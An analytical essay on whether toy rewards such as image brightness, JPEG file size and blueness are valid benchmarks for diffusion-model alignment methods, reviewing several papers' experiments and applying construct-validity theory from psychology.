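# Toy rewards as benchmarks for methods that align models to human intent

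## Reward functions and the claim that toy tasks test alignment methods

A reward function is a rule that gives each output of a generative model a number, which a method then tries to raise. Many rewards stand in for something people want, such as a picture that matches its description, but toy rewards do not. A short program computes them from the output, and nobody wants them maximized for their own sake. Examples are an image's brightness and its file size. Researchers use toy rewards as benchmarks for alignment methods, which are procedures that change a model, or the way it produces samples, so that its outputs score higher on a reward or preference. The practice is most common in image generation and continues today. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026), for example, compares samplers by the file size of their images and by a learned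 aesthetic score. The question is how much researchers can learn from such a comparison about the target, meaning what people want from the output, whether or not a program can compute it.

Whether a toy task tests an alignment method depends partly on what "alignment" means. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it as modifying a model so that its outputs and behavior adhere to "specified human preferences or values". *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser usage, in which optimizing any downstream reward, such as protein stability, counts as an alignment problem. Making an image darker to increase a reward is always alignment in this looser sense, but it meets Lamba and colleagues' definition only if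 someone wanted the image darker.

### From noise to image

To train a diffusion model, a program gradually adds random noise to real images until almost nothing of the picture remains, and a neural network learns to reverse each step. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise with each pass. Ramesh and Mardani (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, use 18 passes for small images of a given category and 50 for images made from text. When an image is made from text, the network also receives the user's prompt, which describes the wanted picture, so that the result fits the description.

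Many models, including Stable Diffusion, do this work on a compressed version of the image. A color picture of 512 by 512 pixels then corresponds to a block of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, 48 times fewer than the picture contains, and a decoder turns the finished block into pixels. Newer systems such as FLUX.1-dev and QwenImage, which *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) describes as mainstream, use flow matching, a related technique that also starts from noise and proceeds in steps.

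The noise is the only source of randomness in sampling. Some samplers draw it once, at the start, while others add fresh noise at every step. In both cases, the noise determines the image for a given model and prompt. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore adjust the noise to increase the reward.

### Three ways to raise a reward

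The simplest method, best-of-N sampling, leaves the model unchanged. It draws N images for the same prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give an example small enough to work by hand. A model has two equally likely outputs, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. Best-of-N returns the bad output only if all N draws are bad, which happens with probability 1/2ᴺ, so four draws cut the failure rate from 50 percent to about 6 percent. In *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that the method uses the reward only after the images are finished. This is wasteful because the average image drawn is no better than before, and finding a rare kind of image may take a very large N.

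Search and guidance use the reward while the image is still forming. A reward for finished images is not very informative on a half-noisy one, so the network usually predicts the finished image in a single step, and the reward is applied to that prediction. Ramesh and Mardani use such predictions to search over the injected noise. At each step, their algorithm tries several noise candidates, some close to the best found so far and some newly drawn, and keeps the one whose predicted image scores highest.

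Guidance instead pushes each denoising step in a direction that should raise the reward. If the reward is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the score, the gradient gives the direction. The size of a JPEG file is not differentiable, so guidance on it has to estimate a direction from samples. Kim and colleagues do not need the reward's gradient. They denoise several images in parallel and pull the others toward the one whose prediction scores highest.

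Search and guidance add computation to every image, while fine-tuning changes the network itself and takes a lot of computation once. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats denoising as a chain of decisions. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image; the action is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner image; and the reward comes when the image is complete. The algorithm generates a batch of images, scores them, adjusts the network to make the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable, and repeats the process. It needs only a number from the reward, so it works as readily with file size as with a neural network's score. Lamba and colleagues also describe other fine-tuning methods, some of which pass the reward's gradient back through the sampling steps, while others train directly on pairs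 of images of which people preferred one.

### The common objective

Uehara and colleagues show that the methods that work during sampling can, for the most part, be read as approximate solutions to one problem. Beirami and colleagues set out the same problem for language models. For a given prompt, it is to choose the distribution of outputs p that maximizes

E[r(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here E[r(x)] is the average reward of the steered model's outputs x, and p₀ is the original model's output distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the steered model's distribution p has moved from p₀. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable an output is under p than under p₀, averaged over the steered model's outputs. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the steered model concentrates on images that the original rarely made. The number β sets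 how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

The solution multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r(x)/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. With β = 1, an extra point of reward multiplies an output's probability relative to other outputs by about 2.7. Uehara and colleagues interpret the original probability as an output's naturalness and the exponential as its functionality.

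Best-of-n has no explicit penalty for diverging from the original model, but Beirami and colleagues prove that its divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n, a formula that earlier work had taken to be exact. They also prove that its output beats a new sample from the original model at most n/(n+1) of the time. For n = 4, these limits are 0.64 and 80 percent. The divergence bound can be very loose. In the two-output example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n becomes. Researchers usually compare methods by plotting reward against divergence, and they favor the method that achieves more reward at the same divergence.

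Papers differ in how they apply this formula. Black and colleagues maximize expected reward with no penalty term. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Steepest Guidance*, include the penalty in their theory but cannot measure the divergence of the final images directly, so in one experiment they increase blueness and check for drift with a separate score of how well the image matches its prompt. Even an exact penalty protects only what the original model could already do, and r is the only term in the objective that can represent what people want.

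### From file size to human judgement

Rewards differ in how much human judgement they include. Those computed by formula from pixels or files, such as brightness, blueness and compressibility, include none. They also have no measurement error because, for example, a program measures the size of a file exactly.

Rewards based on classifiers depend on human input indirectly, through the labels and captions in the training data. Ramesh and Mardani reward an image for the probability that a classifier assigns to the intended category. For images generated from text, they use the CLIP score, a network's estimate of how well an image matches a text. Black and colleagues have a vision-language model describe the image, then reward the similarity between that description and the prompt.

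Reward models learn from people's judgments of images. The LAION aesthetic predictor, which appears in many of these comparisons, learned from 176,000 human ratings. ImageReward learned from about 137,000 comparisons between images made for the same prompt. Unlike ImageReward, the aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so an attractive picture of the wrong animal can score well.

A further step is to collect fresh human judgements, in which people look at the new outputs and say which they prefer. Such studies are slow and expensive, which is most of the reason the cheaper scores exist. A computable reward that stands in for the target is a proxy for it. A toy reward is usually not even a proxy, since nobody proposes blueness as a measure of what users want from a picture.

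### The method, the reward and the resulting model

A score at the end of an experiment can help evaluate the method, the reward or the resulting model, but each requires different evidence. To evaluate a method, researchers hold the starting model and the reward fixed and compare how much reward each method attains with the same resources, as Black and colleagues do when they plot reward against the number of reward queries. To evaluate a reward, researchers hold the images fixed and check whether the reward ranks them as people would. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) reports this as the share of image pairs on which a reward model agrees with the human choice. Guessing would give 50 percent, and most of the figures in the survey are below 80 percent.

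The resulting model needs a separate test of whether its images give people what they wanted. The reward that the method raised is a poor measure of this. Liu and colleagues warn that scoring a model with the reward it was optimized for, or a similar one, is circular and can inflate the result. A table of attained rewards is therefore evidence of how well methods raise a reward, and is evidence of how well the models serve people only to the extent that the reward has separately been shown to match people's judgments.

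### The inference and its weaker neighbor

The inference is that if method A beats method B on a toy reward, A will serve human intent better than B. Papers tend to suggest this through their wording more than they argue for it. Tang and colleagues introduce "the alignment problem of diffusion models" with two sample objectives, increasing darkness and improving aesthetics, as though they were the same kind of objective. In their introduction, Ramesh and Mardani describe a reward gain of up to 164 percent as an "improvement in sample quality".

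Takakura and colleagues test their own method, steepest guidance, on both toy rewards and reward models. They compare it with SVDD, which repeatedly selects the most promising partial images, and with DOIT, another form of guidance. The toy rewards are blueness and compressibility, and the reward models are ImageReward and PickScore, which both model human preferences. For the prompt "A portrait photo of a golden-yellow lion", with 32 images per method, steepest guidance ranks first, SVDD second and DOIT third on all four rewards and both image models tested. This consistent order appears to support the claim that toy tasks test alignment methods, but the margins vary widely between rewards. On Stable Diffusion, SVDD achieves about 8 percent of steepest guidance's gain in blueness and about 94 percent of its gain in PickScore, so the blueness result alone would suggest a much larger difference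 than PickScore shows. PickScore and ImageReward are also computed, so their agreement with the toy rewards involves no new human judgement of the images.

It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that A is the stronger optimizer, meaning that it attains more of the reward it is told to raise, given the same model and budget. Black and colleagues mostly limit themselves to this claim. They chose file size partly because captions rarely mention it, so a user cannot prompt for a small file and any success has to come from the method. They compare algorithms on compressibility, incompressibility and aesthetic quality because these tasks "isolate the effectiveness of the RL approach" from questions about their vision-language reward. They conclude that their algorithms are "more effective optimizers" than the alternatives. A toy reward is a sensible way to test that conclusion, and its lack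 of measurement error is an advantage.

The claim that the stronger optimizer also aligns models better with human intent needs two more premises. First, its lead must persist when the reward changes from file size to something meant to represent what people want, such as a preference model. Second, higher scores on that preference model must go with outputs closer to what people want, at the reward levels the methods reach. An experiment on file size gives some evidence for the first premise, and how much depends on how similar the two rewards are as optimization problems. It gives no evidence about how closely a preference model follows people's judgements. If the preference model is flawed, the stronger optimizer may even be the worse choice, because it can keep raising the score after the outputs stop improving, a failure known as overoptimization.

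## Brightness, compressibility and other computed rewards in published comparisons

In 2023, Black and colleagues used file size as a reward when comparing fine-tuning algorithms because they wanted differences between the algorithms to be easy to interpret. They generated every image at 512 by 512 pixels and saved it as a JPEG, so that file size depended only on how well the image compressed. One task rewarded small files and another rewarded large ones.

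### The case for file size

Users cannot prompt for a small file, so better wording could not have achieved the same gain. Using one reward for small files and another for large files adds a control, because an algorithm that merely blurred images as a side effect of training would do well on the first and badly on the second. The best algorithm shrank files by removing backgrounds and smoothing what remained, and enlarged them by adding fine-grained noise and sharp edges, which JPEG compresses poorly.

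File size also involves no learned model that an algorithm could exploit. When Black and colleagues rewarded images according to a vision-language model's description of them, the fine-tuned generator learned to raise its score by writing something like the requested number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. This can't happen with JPEG compression, because the reward is the file size itself. Only the two file-size tasks have this advantage, since the third task in the comparison uses the aesthetic predictor, which is a learned model.

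Rewards also differ in how much compute they need. The vision-language model needed its own machine with eight graphics processors, whereas any computer can measure a file's size. When a reward takes little compute, it is practical to run several algorithms for tens of thousands of queries each and plot their progress from start to finish.

Black and colleagues compared two versions of their algorithm with two versions of reward-weighted regression, which retrains a model on its own images and gives more weight to those with high rewards. Both versions of their algorithm did better at producing small files, large files and images with high aesthetic scores. Their algorithm collected 256 images between rounds of training, while reward-weighted regression collected 10,000. Because this difference may have affected the results, they also tested reward-weighted regression with other numbers of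 images. Collecting fewer images per round helped up to a point, but reward-weighted regression still did worse.

File size is a very good reward for comparing optimizers. But when Black and colleagues wanted "a reward function that would be useful to a human user", they used an aesthetic predictor.

### Six ways to search for better noise

Ramesh and Mardani used file size as a reward to compare methods that leave the model unchanged and search for noise that leads to a high-reward image. Their work appeared at NeurIPS 2025, and the preprint gives the rewards, budgets and scores.

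Most of the experiments use EDM, a diffusion model that makes images of 64 by 64 pixels in the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. There are three rewards. Brightness is the luminance of the image, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B

R, G and B are the red, green and blue values. The weights reflect how bright each color looks to people, so a pure green image scores about 0.72 and a pure blue one about 0.07. Only a white image scores 1. The compressibility reward converts the number of bytes in the most heavily compressed JPEG version of the image to a score. The third reward is an ImageNet classifier's probability for the intended category.

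The six methods differ in how much of the noise they explore:

- Naive sampling draws one image and keeps it.
- Best-of-4 is best-of-N sampling with four images.
- Beam search carries two partial images forward, tries four noise candidates at each step, and keeps the two results whose predicted final images score highest.
- Monte Carlo tree search also chooses among four fixed candidates per step, but it runs trial denoisings to the end and uses the rewards of the finished images to decide. Ramesh and Mardani treat it as an approximate upper bound for methods restricted to those candidates.
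- Zero-order search starts each step from random noise and moves 20 times to the best of four nearby candidates.
- Their own method, ε-greedy search, does the same, except that each candidate has a 40 percent chance of being a new random draw instead of a neighbor.

Nearly all the computing time goes into running the denoising network, so Ramesh and Mardani measure cost by the number of network calls per image. These are the average rewards on EDM, with 18 denoising steps:

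| Method | Network calls | Brightness | Compressibility | Classifier probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | 18 | 0.497 | 0.356 | 0.378 |
| Best-of-4 | 72 | 0.577 | 0.422 | 0.546 |
| Beam search | 144 | 0.633 | 0.468 | 0.554 |
| Tree search | 3,888 | 0.758 | 0.540 | 0.967 |
| Zero-order search | 1,440 | 0.608 | 0.375 | 0.626 |
| ε-greedy search | 1,440 | 0.981 | 0.721 | 0.989 |

Each reward is an average over 36 images with randomly chosen categories. Ramesh and Mardani also give a standard deviation for each, between 0.00 and 0.07, calculated from 20 generations for a given prompt. The standard deviation measures how much the score varies with the noise, but not how much the average would change with a different set of 36 categories.

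They then repeated the comparison on Stable Diffusion, with 512-by-512 images, 50 steps and short prompts such as "a toucan". Here the CLIP score replaces the classifier:

| Method | Network calls at 50 steps | Brightness | Compressibility | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | 50 | 0.480 | 0.631 | 0.246 |
| Best-of-4 | 200 | 0.516 | 0.685 | 0.267 |
| Beam search | 400 | 0.498 | 0.701 | 0.268 |
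| Tree search | 30,000 | 0.608 | 0.732 | 0.289 |
| Zero-order search | 4,000 | 0.576 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| ε-greedy search | 4,000 | 0.711 | 0.805 | 0.297 |

The preprint lists the same call counts for EDM and Stable Diffusion, although the number of calls depends on the number of steps. The counts in the second table apply the preprint's formulas to Stable Diffusion's 50 steps, except for beam search. The preprint's formula for beam search gives 108 calls on EDM, but its table lists 144, and the second table's count of 400 uses the same arithmetic as the 144. The recalculation matters most for tree search, whose number of calls grows with the square of the number of steps. Tree search makes 2.7 times as many calls as ε-greedy search on EDM and 7.5 times as many on Stable Diffusion.

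ε-greedy search comes first in every reward column and tree search second. Much of the lead over the simple methods could be a matter of budget, however. Best-of-4 makes 72 network calls on EDM, and with the 1,440 that ε-greedy search uses, it could have drawn 80 images instead of four. Ramesh and Mardani also increased the number of candidates for all methods, but at any given number, ε-greedy search still makes 20 times as many calls as best-of-N.

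Zero-order search is the fairest comparison because it has the same budget and differs only in lacking the random draws. Adding them raises brightness from 0.608 to 0.981 and compressibility from 0.375 to 0.721. Ramesh and Mardani looked into why and found that new random draws kept scoring highest early in denoising. In the middle steps, a few random draws reached a good region and small moves then improved on it. They therefore tried running all 20 rounds of search only at intermediate noise levels, which more than halved the number of calls and changed the rewards by no more than 0.04. The toy rewards helped them learn something about search that does not depend on anyone wanting bright images.

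### From rewards to "generation quality"

Ramesh and Mardani conclude more broadly that their method "achieves state-of-the-art generation quality". Their headline gain of 164 percent refers to the rise in classifier probability from 0.378 to 0.989, which is a 162 percent increase. On Stable Diffusion, they report gains of 48 percent in brightness, 26 percent in compressibility and 20 percent in CLIP score. Calculated from their printed scores, the gains are 48, 28 and 21 percent.

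These discrepancies are trivial. A more serious problem is that the same function guides the search and scores the result in every column. The tables do not show how the classifier rated the images from the brightness search, or whether the most compressible images still matched their prompts. Ramesh and Mardani had the images and the scoring programs, so they could have checked with little extra work. They do discuss sample images, and they cite prompts that conflict with the reward, such as "a black lizard" for brightness, as evidence that the method stays faithful to the prompt, but the reader has to judge that by eye.

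In a section on limitations, they acknowledge that they scored images one at a time and leave population-based metrics to future work. The best known of these metrics, FID, compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real ones. They defend their choice by saying that optimizing a single objective "has become somewhat of a standard practice", and cite Black and colleagues as having used "the exact same experimental setup".

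Both studies use a file-size reward, but they have little else in common. Black and colleagues changed the network's weights and had no brightness task. Their reasons for choosing file size also do not support a claim about generation quality, because users have usually never thought to ask for a reward they cannot express in a prompt.

### Checking the compressibility formula

The preprint's formula for compressibility does not seem to describe the experiment. With b for the number of bytes in the compressed file, Ramesh and Mardani give the reward as

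1 − (3000 − b)/b

They chose the constant 3,000 after compressing 50 real ImageNet pictures. The fraction equals 3000/b − 1, so the whole expression simplifies to

2 − 3000/b

The score increases with the file size b. A file of 1,500 bytes scores 0, one of 2,000 bytes scores 0.5 and one of 3,000 bytes scores 1. Taken literally, the formula rewards images that compress badly. Ramesh and Mardani intended the score to stay between 0 and 1, but a 1,000-byte file scores −1 and a 6,000-byte file scores 1.5.

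The rest of the preprint suggests that the search favored small files. Ramesh and Mardani report that it blurred the content, shrank or hid the subject and replaced photographic detail with a cartoon style. With extreme settings, it produced images of a single color. They also describe "a potted fern with hundreds of leaves" as a hard prompt for this reward. That makes sense only if the aim is a small file, because all those leaves take up bytes. A misprint is therefore the most likely explanation, though confirming it would require the code.

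The order of the methods in the compressibility column does not depend on which formula was used, because all six were scored with the same one, but the size of the gain does. ε-greedy search raises the average score on EDM from 0.356 to 0.721, or by 102 percent. If the printed formula is correct, the files grew from roughly 1,830 to 2,350 bytes. If the "1 −" at the front is a mistake, they shrank by about 21 percent. If the intended formula was 1 − b/3000, they shrank by about 57 percent. These conversions treat the average score as the score of one typical file. A percentage gain on a scale like this is hard to interpret without the formula, so reporting the bytes would be more informative.

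The preprint gives only one constant, which Ramesh and Mardani chose for images of 64 by 64 pixels, and Stable Diffusion's images have 64 times as many pixels. Stable Diffusion's higher compressibility scores therefore do not show that its images compress better than the other model's.

### Brightness, darkness and blueness

Rewards with the same name can differ between papers. Tang and colleagues define brightness as the average of all pixel values, weighting each color equally, and darkness as the negative of that average. Pure blue and pure green are equally bright by this measure, but green is about ten times brighter by Ramesh and Mardani's luminance formula.

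Tang and colleagues stress-tested their method by pairing a brightness reward with prompts for black animals and a darkness reward with prompts for white ones, so that raising the reward conflicted with following the prompt. They could then tell from the animal's color whether the method still followed the prompt and whether a penalty on improbable noise helped. Toy rewards suit this test well because the reward only has to conflict with the prompt, whether or not anybody values it.

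They also argue that brightness and darkness have practical uses, since people sometimes want a very dark or very bright background and the base models cannot produce one from a prompt alone. This is a fair objection to calling such rewards useless, but the rewards capture only part of such a request. Someone who asks for a black duck on a white background wants the duck to stay black, and an average over all pixels rises just as much when the duck turns white.

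Tang and colleagues' experiments with file size instead test how well a method works when it cannot calculate the reward's gradient. They tried several ways of estimating the gradient, on both file size and the aesthetic predictor. One adds random noise to the finished image and measures how the reward changes. It performed poorly with the aesthetic predictor, which they attribute to the predictor working only on proper images. A JPEG encoder, by contrast, can compress any array of pixels. This makes file size a clean test, but it can also hide a weakness that appears with a learned reward.

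The practice was still current in September 2026, when Takakura and colleagues tested steepest guidance on blueness and compressibility alongside two preference models. They define blueness as the average over all pixels of

B − R − G

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, pure blue scores 1, black 0, white −1 and yellow −2. Darkening a picture therefore usually raises its blueness score, even if the picture looks no bluer. For the golden-yellow lion on Stable Diffusion, steepest guidance raised the average score from −0.72 to −0.12, still below the score of a black image.

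Their compressibility reward is easier to interpret than Ramesh and Mardani's. It is the negative of the JPEG's size in bytes at quality setting 95, divided by 10,000. For the same prompt and model, the score rose from −14.35 to −5.25, so the average file shrank from 143,500 to 52,500 bytes.

Takakura and colleagues adjusted the method for each of their four rewards. On Stable Diffusion, which took 160 steps, they applied guidance during the first 50 for blueness and compressibility, because these rewards depend on the overall structure of the image, which forms early. For the preference models, they applied it during the last 40. They also tuned the strength of the guidance for each reward. For the lion on Stable Diffusion, the best setting was 500 for blueness and 40 or 50 for the preference models. These are sensible engineering decisions, but they mean the toy results and the preference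 results come from different configurations of the method.

### Symmetry

A reward for symmetrical images gives the best example of what a computed reward can reveal. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on seven rewards, with two hours on four graphics processors for each method. To measure symmetry they compare an image I with its mirror image:

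‖I − flip(I)‖₁ / std(I)

The numerator adds up the absolute differences between corresponding pixels, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the pixel values. The method tries to minimize this ratio. Wu and colleagues divide by the standard deviation, which measures contrast, because the method could otherwise lower the numerator by fading the image toward a single color. They also add a CLIP score to the objective to keep the image close to the prompt.

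The five rival methods ended with symmetry scores between 0.725 and 0.784, while Wu and colleagues' own method reached 0.055. They attribute the difference to which denoising steps each method trains. An image's layout takes shape in the early steps, and most of the rivals train mainly on the late ones to save memory. On the preference model HPS v2.1, the new method scored 40.6 and the best rival 39.4, so a reader who saw only that score could easily miss how little control the rivals have over layout.

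Authors use the word "compressibility" loosely. In the same study, Wu and colleagues needed a reward with a gradient, which file size does not have, so they measured the squared error between an image and its JPEG version. This error need not rank two images in the same order as their file sizes. Wu and colleagues also left out FID and similar measures of image quality, explaining that their comparison was about optimizing a given reward.

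## Construct validity: what a toy-reward score measures

A program can measure the size of a file exactly, but drawing a conclusion about an alignment method from that number requires an argument. Psychologists have the same problem with tests. Even if a child's test is marked correctly, the claim that the score reflects the child's intelligence is an interpretation and can be wrong. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports such an interpretation. The term comes from American psychology in the 1950s, and researchers now apply it to machine-learning benchmarks too.

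### Scores and their interpretation

The simplest way to validate a test is to compare it with a criterion, an independent measure of whatever the tester cares about. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) give the example of an employer who tests how well workers manipulate blocks only because the scores may predict something else that matters. A correlation between the scores and that criterion is enough to show that they do. Testers use construct validation when they have no criterion they accept as fully adequate. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that people are assumed to have and that their test results are assumed to reflect.

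Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. If someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, however, a rival explanation is that it may instead pick out students with academic ambitions. Researchers can decide between the two by collecting evidence where the two explanations imply different results. Ambition becomes an unlikely explanation if high scorers also think less efficiently under painful electric shocks and the scores are unrelated to social class or vocational aims.

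Toy rewards can be defended by either route. Brightness could be like the block test. Nobody wants maximally bright pictures, but the methods that produce them might also serve users best. This defense needs a criterion, such as fresh human judgements of the outputs of many methods, and a correlation between those judgements and the toy scores, but it doesn't need a theory that explains the correlation. The second defense is that a toy score measures a construct, optimizing ability, which also matters to users. Researchers can start on this defense without human judgements, but they have to rule out other explanations of the score.

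Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning of a score, not to the test itself. The same score can support one interpretation but not another. For example, the average brightness of 0.98 that Ramesh and Mardani's ε-greedy search reaches is excellent evidence that the images are bright, fairly good evidence that the search is powerful, and poor evidence that anyone would be happy with the images.

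Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject this focus on interpretation. They hold that a test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. By this standard, a brightness score could well measure the power of a search, since a more powerful search produces brighter images when brightness is the reward. It could not measure how well a method serves human intent, because what a user wants has no effect on the score. This would be true even if brightness correlated with human approval. If more computation happened to raise both, for example, brightness would help predict approval without measuring it.

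For toy rewards, the two accounts lead to much the same verdict. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, consider them complementary, one describing what validity is and the other how to establish it. They adopt the version based on interpretation and apply it to machine-learning benchmarks. In their notation, a set of measurements M(F) on models F supports an inference I only together with further assumptions A:

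M(F) ∧ A → I

Researchers should state the inference they want to draw and list the conditions under which it would hold. They should then collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. More abstract inferences need more conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, because one failed step can invalidate the inference even if the others are sound.

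When researchers collected a new test set for ImageNet in the same way as the original, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude from this that ImageNet is a better guide to which models classify images well than to how often a model will be wrong elsewhere. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use toy rewards only to rank methods. However, both test sets posed the same kind of problem, with people supplying the correct answers, whereas brightness and human intent pose different problems.

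Precise measurement does not solve these validity problems. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish validity from reliability, which is the degree to which similar inputs yield similar results. A file-size reward is about as reliable as a measure can be. The paper illustrates the difference with American programs that offer extra care to the patients who need it most. Many select patients by their predicted healthcare costs because they have records of costs but not of needs. Patients with less access to care have lower costs than others who are equally ill, so more accurate cost records would still understate their needs. In one such system, only 18 percent of the selected patients were Black.

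### Measures that are too narrow or too broad

Messick names two ways a measure can fail to match its construct. Construct underrepresentation means the measure is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means the measure is too broad, so scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. A measure can have both faults at once.

File size captures only part of what people want, even when they want small files. Someone who needs product pictures for a website whose visitors have slow connections wants small files, but the pictures still have to show the products. The compressibility reward measures only file size, so an image of a single color scores extremely well even though it would be useless on the website.

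Construct-irrelevant variance can make a test too hard or too easy. Messick illustrates irrelevant difficulty with a test of subject knowledge that requires so much reading that poor readers score below what they know. Similarly, Ramesh and Mardani's prompt for a fern with hundreds of leaves makes a small file hard to produce, however good the method is. This matters little when comparing methods, as long as every method gets the same prompts.

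Irrelevant easiness is harder to deal with. It occurs when clues in a test let some people answer correctly without the ability in question. Ramesh and Mardani's searches blurred the content, which raised compressibility, and hid or shrank the subject, which raised brightness as well. If the score is supposed to show how well a method serves users, these are shortcuts of the same kind. Giving all methods the same prompts does not equalize the effect of these shortcuts, because a stronger search may rely on them more.

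Whether something counts as irrelevant depends on the construct being measured, and Messick calls this a tricky and contentious issue. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, blurring is a good solution if the aim is to find which optimizer shrinks files most, and it becomes a fault only when someone takes the result as evidence about alignment with human intent.

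### Three premises

The inference from a toy reward to human intent has three premises:

1. Method A scores higher than method B on a toy reward.
2. The difference reflects a general ability to optimize, and not a good fit between method A and that one reward.
3. This general ability decides how well a method serves human intent.

Each premise needs its own evidence.

The claim that method A scores higher than method B is about how they would compare on prompts and noise that nobody has tried yet. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the inference from tested cases to untested ones generalization. It requires enough test cases, and they must be independent of the models and come from the population of interest. In Ramesh and Mardani's experiment on EDM, ε-greedy search leads zero-order search in brightness by so much that no plausible choice of prompts would reverse the order. Beam search and best-of-4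 differ by less than 0.01 in classifier probability, which is too little to rank them on 36 images.

The rewards are also not a fully independent test here, because Ramesh and Mardani chose their search settings by comparing the rewards that different values produced. They then used the best settings on Stable Diffusion without adjusting them, which makes the second experiment a fairer test. ε-greedy search also came first in that experiment.

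To show that a score reflects general optimizing ability, researchers need to test every method on several different kinds of reward, with the same budget and amount of tuning. If the same methods score best across these rewards, a good fit between a method and one reward no longer explains the results well. That fit can matter a great deal, as Wu and colleagues' results on symmetry and Takakura and colleagues' results on blueness show.

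Testing the premise about human intent requires people's judgements, or some other criterion that does not come from the reward. Cronbach and Meehl describe a suitable experiment in their discussion of coaching. If coaching raises pupils' test scores and also improves their intellectual work in school, the test has validity as a measure of intellectual functioning, but if it improves only their test-taking, the test has poor validity for that purpose. Using an alignment method to raise a reward is a form of coaching, so the equivalent experiment is to raise the reward by various methods and ask people whether the outputs of the higher-scoring methods are closer to what they wanted.

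### How far the rewards agree

Ramesh and Mardani's results allow a partial test of the claim that toy scores reflect general optimizing ability. If one ability lies behind the scores, the three rewards should put the six methods in roughly the same order. These are the places on EDM, with 1 for the highest reward or the most network calls:

| Method | Network calls | Brightness | Compressibility | Classifier probability |
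|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy search | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tree search | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Beam search | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Zero-order search | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Best-of-4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Naive sampling | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarizes how well two such orders agree. If d is the difference between a method's places in the two orders and n is the number of methods, the correlation is

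ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With six methods, this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/35. Between the brightness and compressibility rankings, zero-order search and best-of-4 swap adjacent ranks and the other four methods keep theirs, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.94. Ramesh and Mardani do not report these correlations, but the values below follow from their printed averages. The last column uses the CLIP score in place of the classifier. In the rows on network calls, methods with equal numbers of calls share a rank, which requires a slightly different formula.

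| Pair | EDM | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and compressibility | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Brightness and classifier or CLIP | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Compressibility and classifier or CLIP | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Network calls and brightness | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Network calls and compressibility | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Network calls and classifier or CLIP | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The methods rank in nearly the same order under each reward. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because only six of the 720 possible orders of six methods agree with a given order at 0.94 or better. The rewards differ in kind, but a shared factor, how strongly each method searches, would explain why the same methods do well on all of them.

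Intelligence researchers have made a very similar inference. Mental tests measure only performance on specific tasks. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes how Charles Spearman used that performance to estimate a hidden factor, g, that varies with performance on all the tasks. The paper points out that this does not settle which abilities count as intelligence, and it cites a long-standing worry that g may differ from one set of tests to another. A factor estimated from brightness, compressibility and a classifier likewise reflects what those three have in common. It may not extend to a reward such as symmetry, which depends on control over layout.

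#### Budget as a rival explanation

The unequal budgets could also explain the agreement, since methods with more network calls tend to score higher. Cronbach and Meehl offer a way to estimate how much this matters. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 percent of the test's reliable variance (the square of 0.40) comes from something other than creativity. Optimizing ability, defined as attaining more reward with the same budget, is likewise independent of budget. For EDM, the same calculation puts the share of variance from something other than optimizing ability at a minimum of 44 percent for compressibility, 66 percent for brightness and 81 percent for the classifier. These figures are very rough because there are only six methods.

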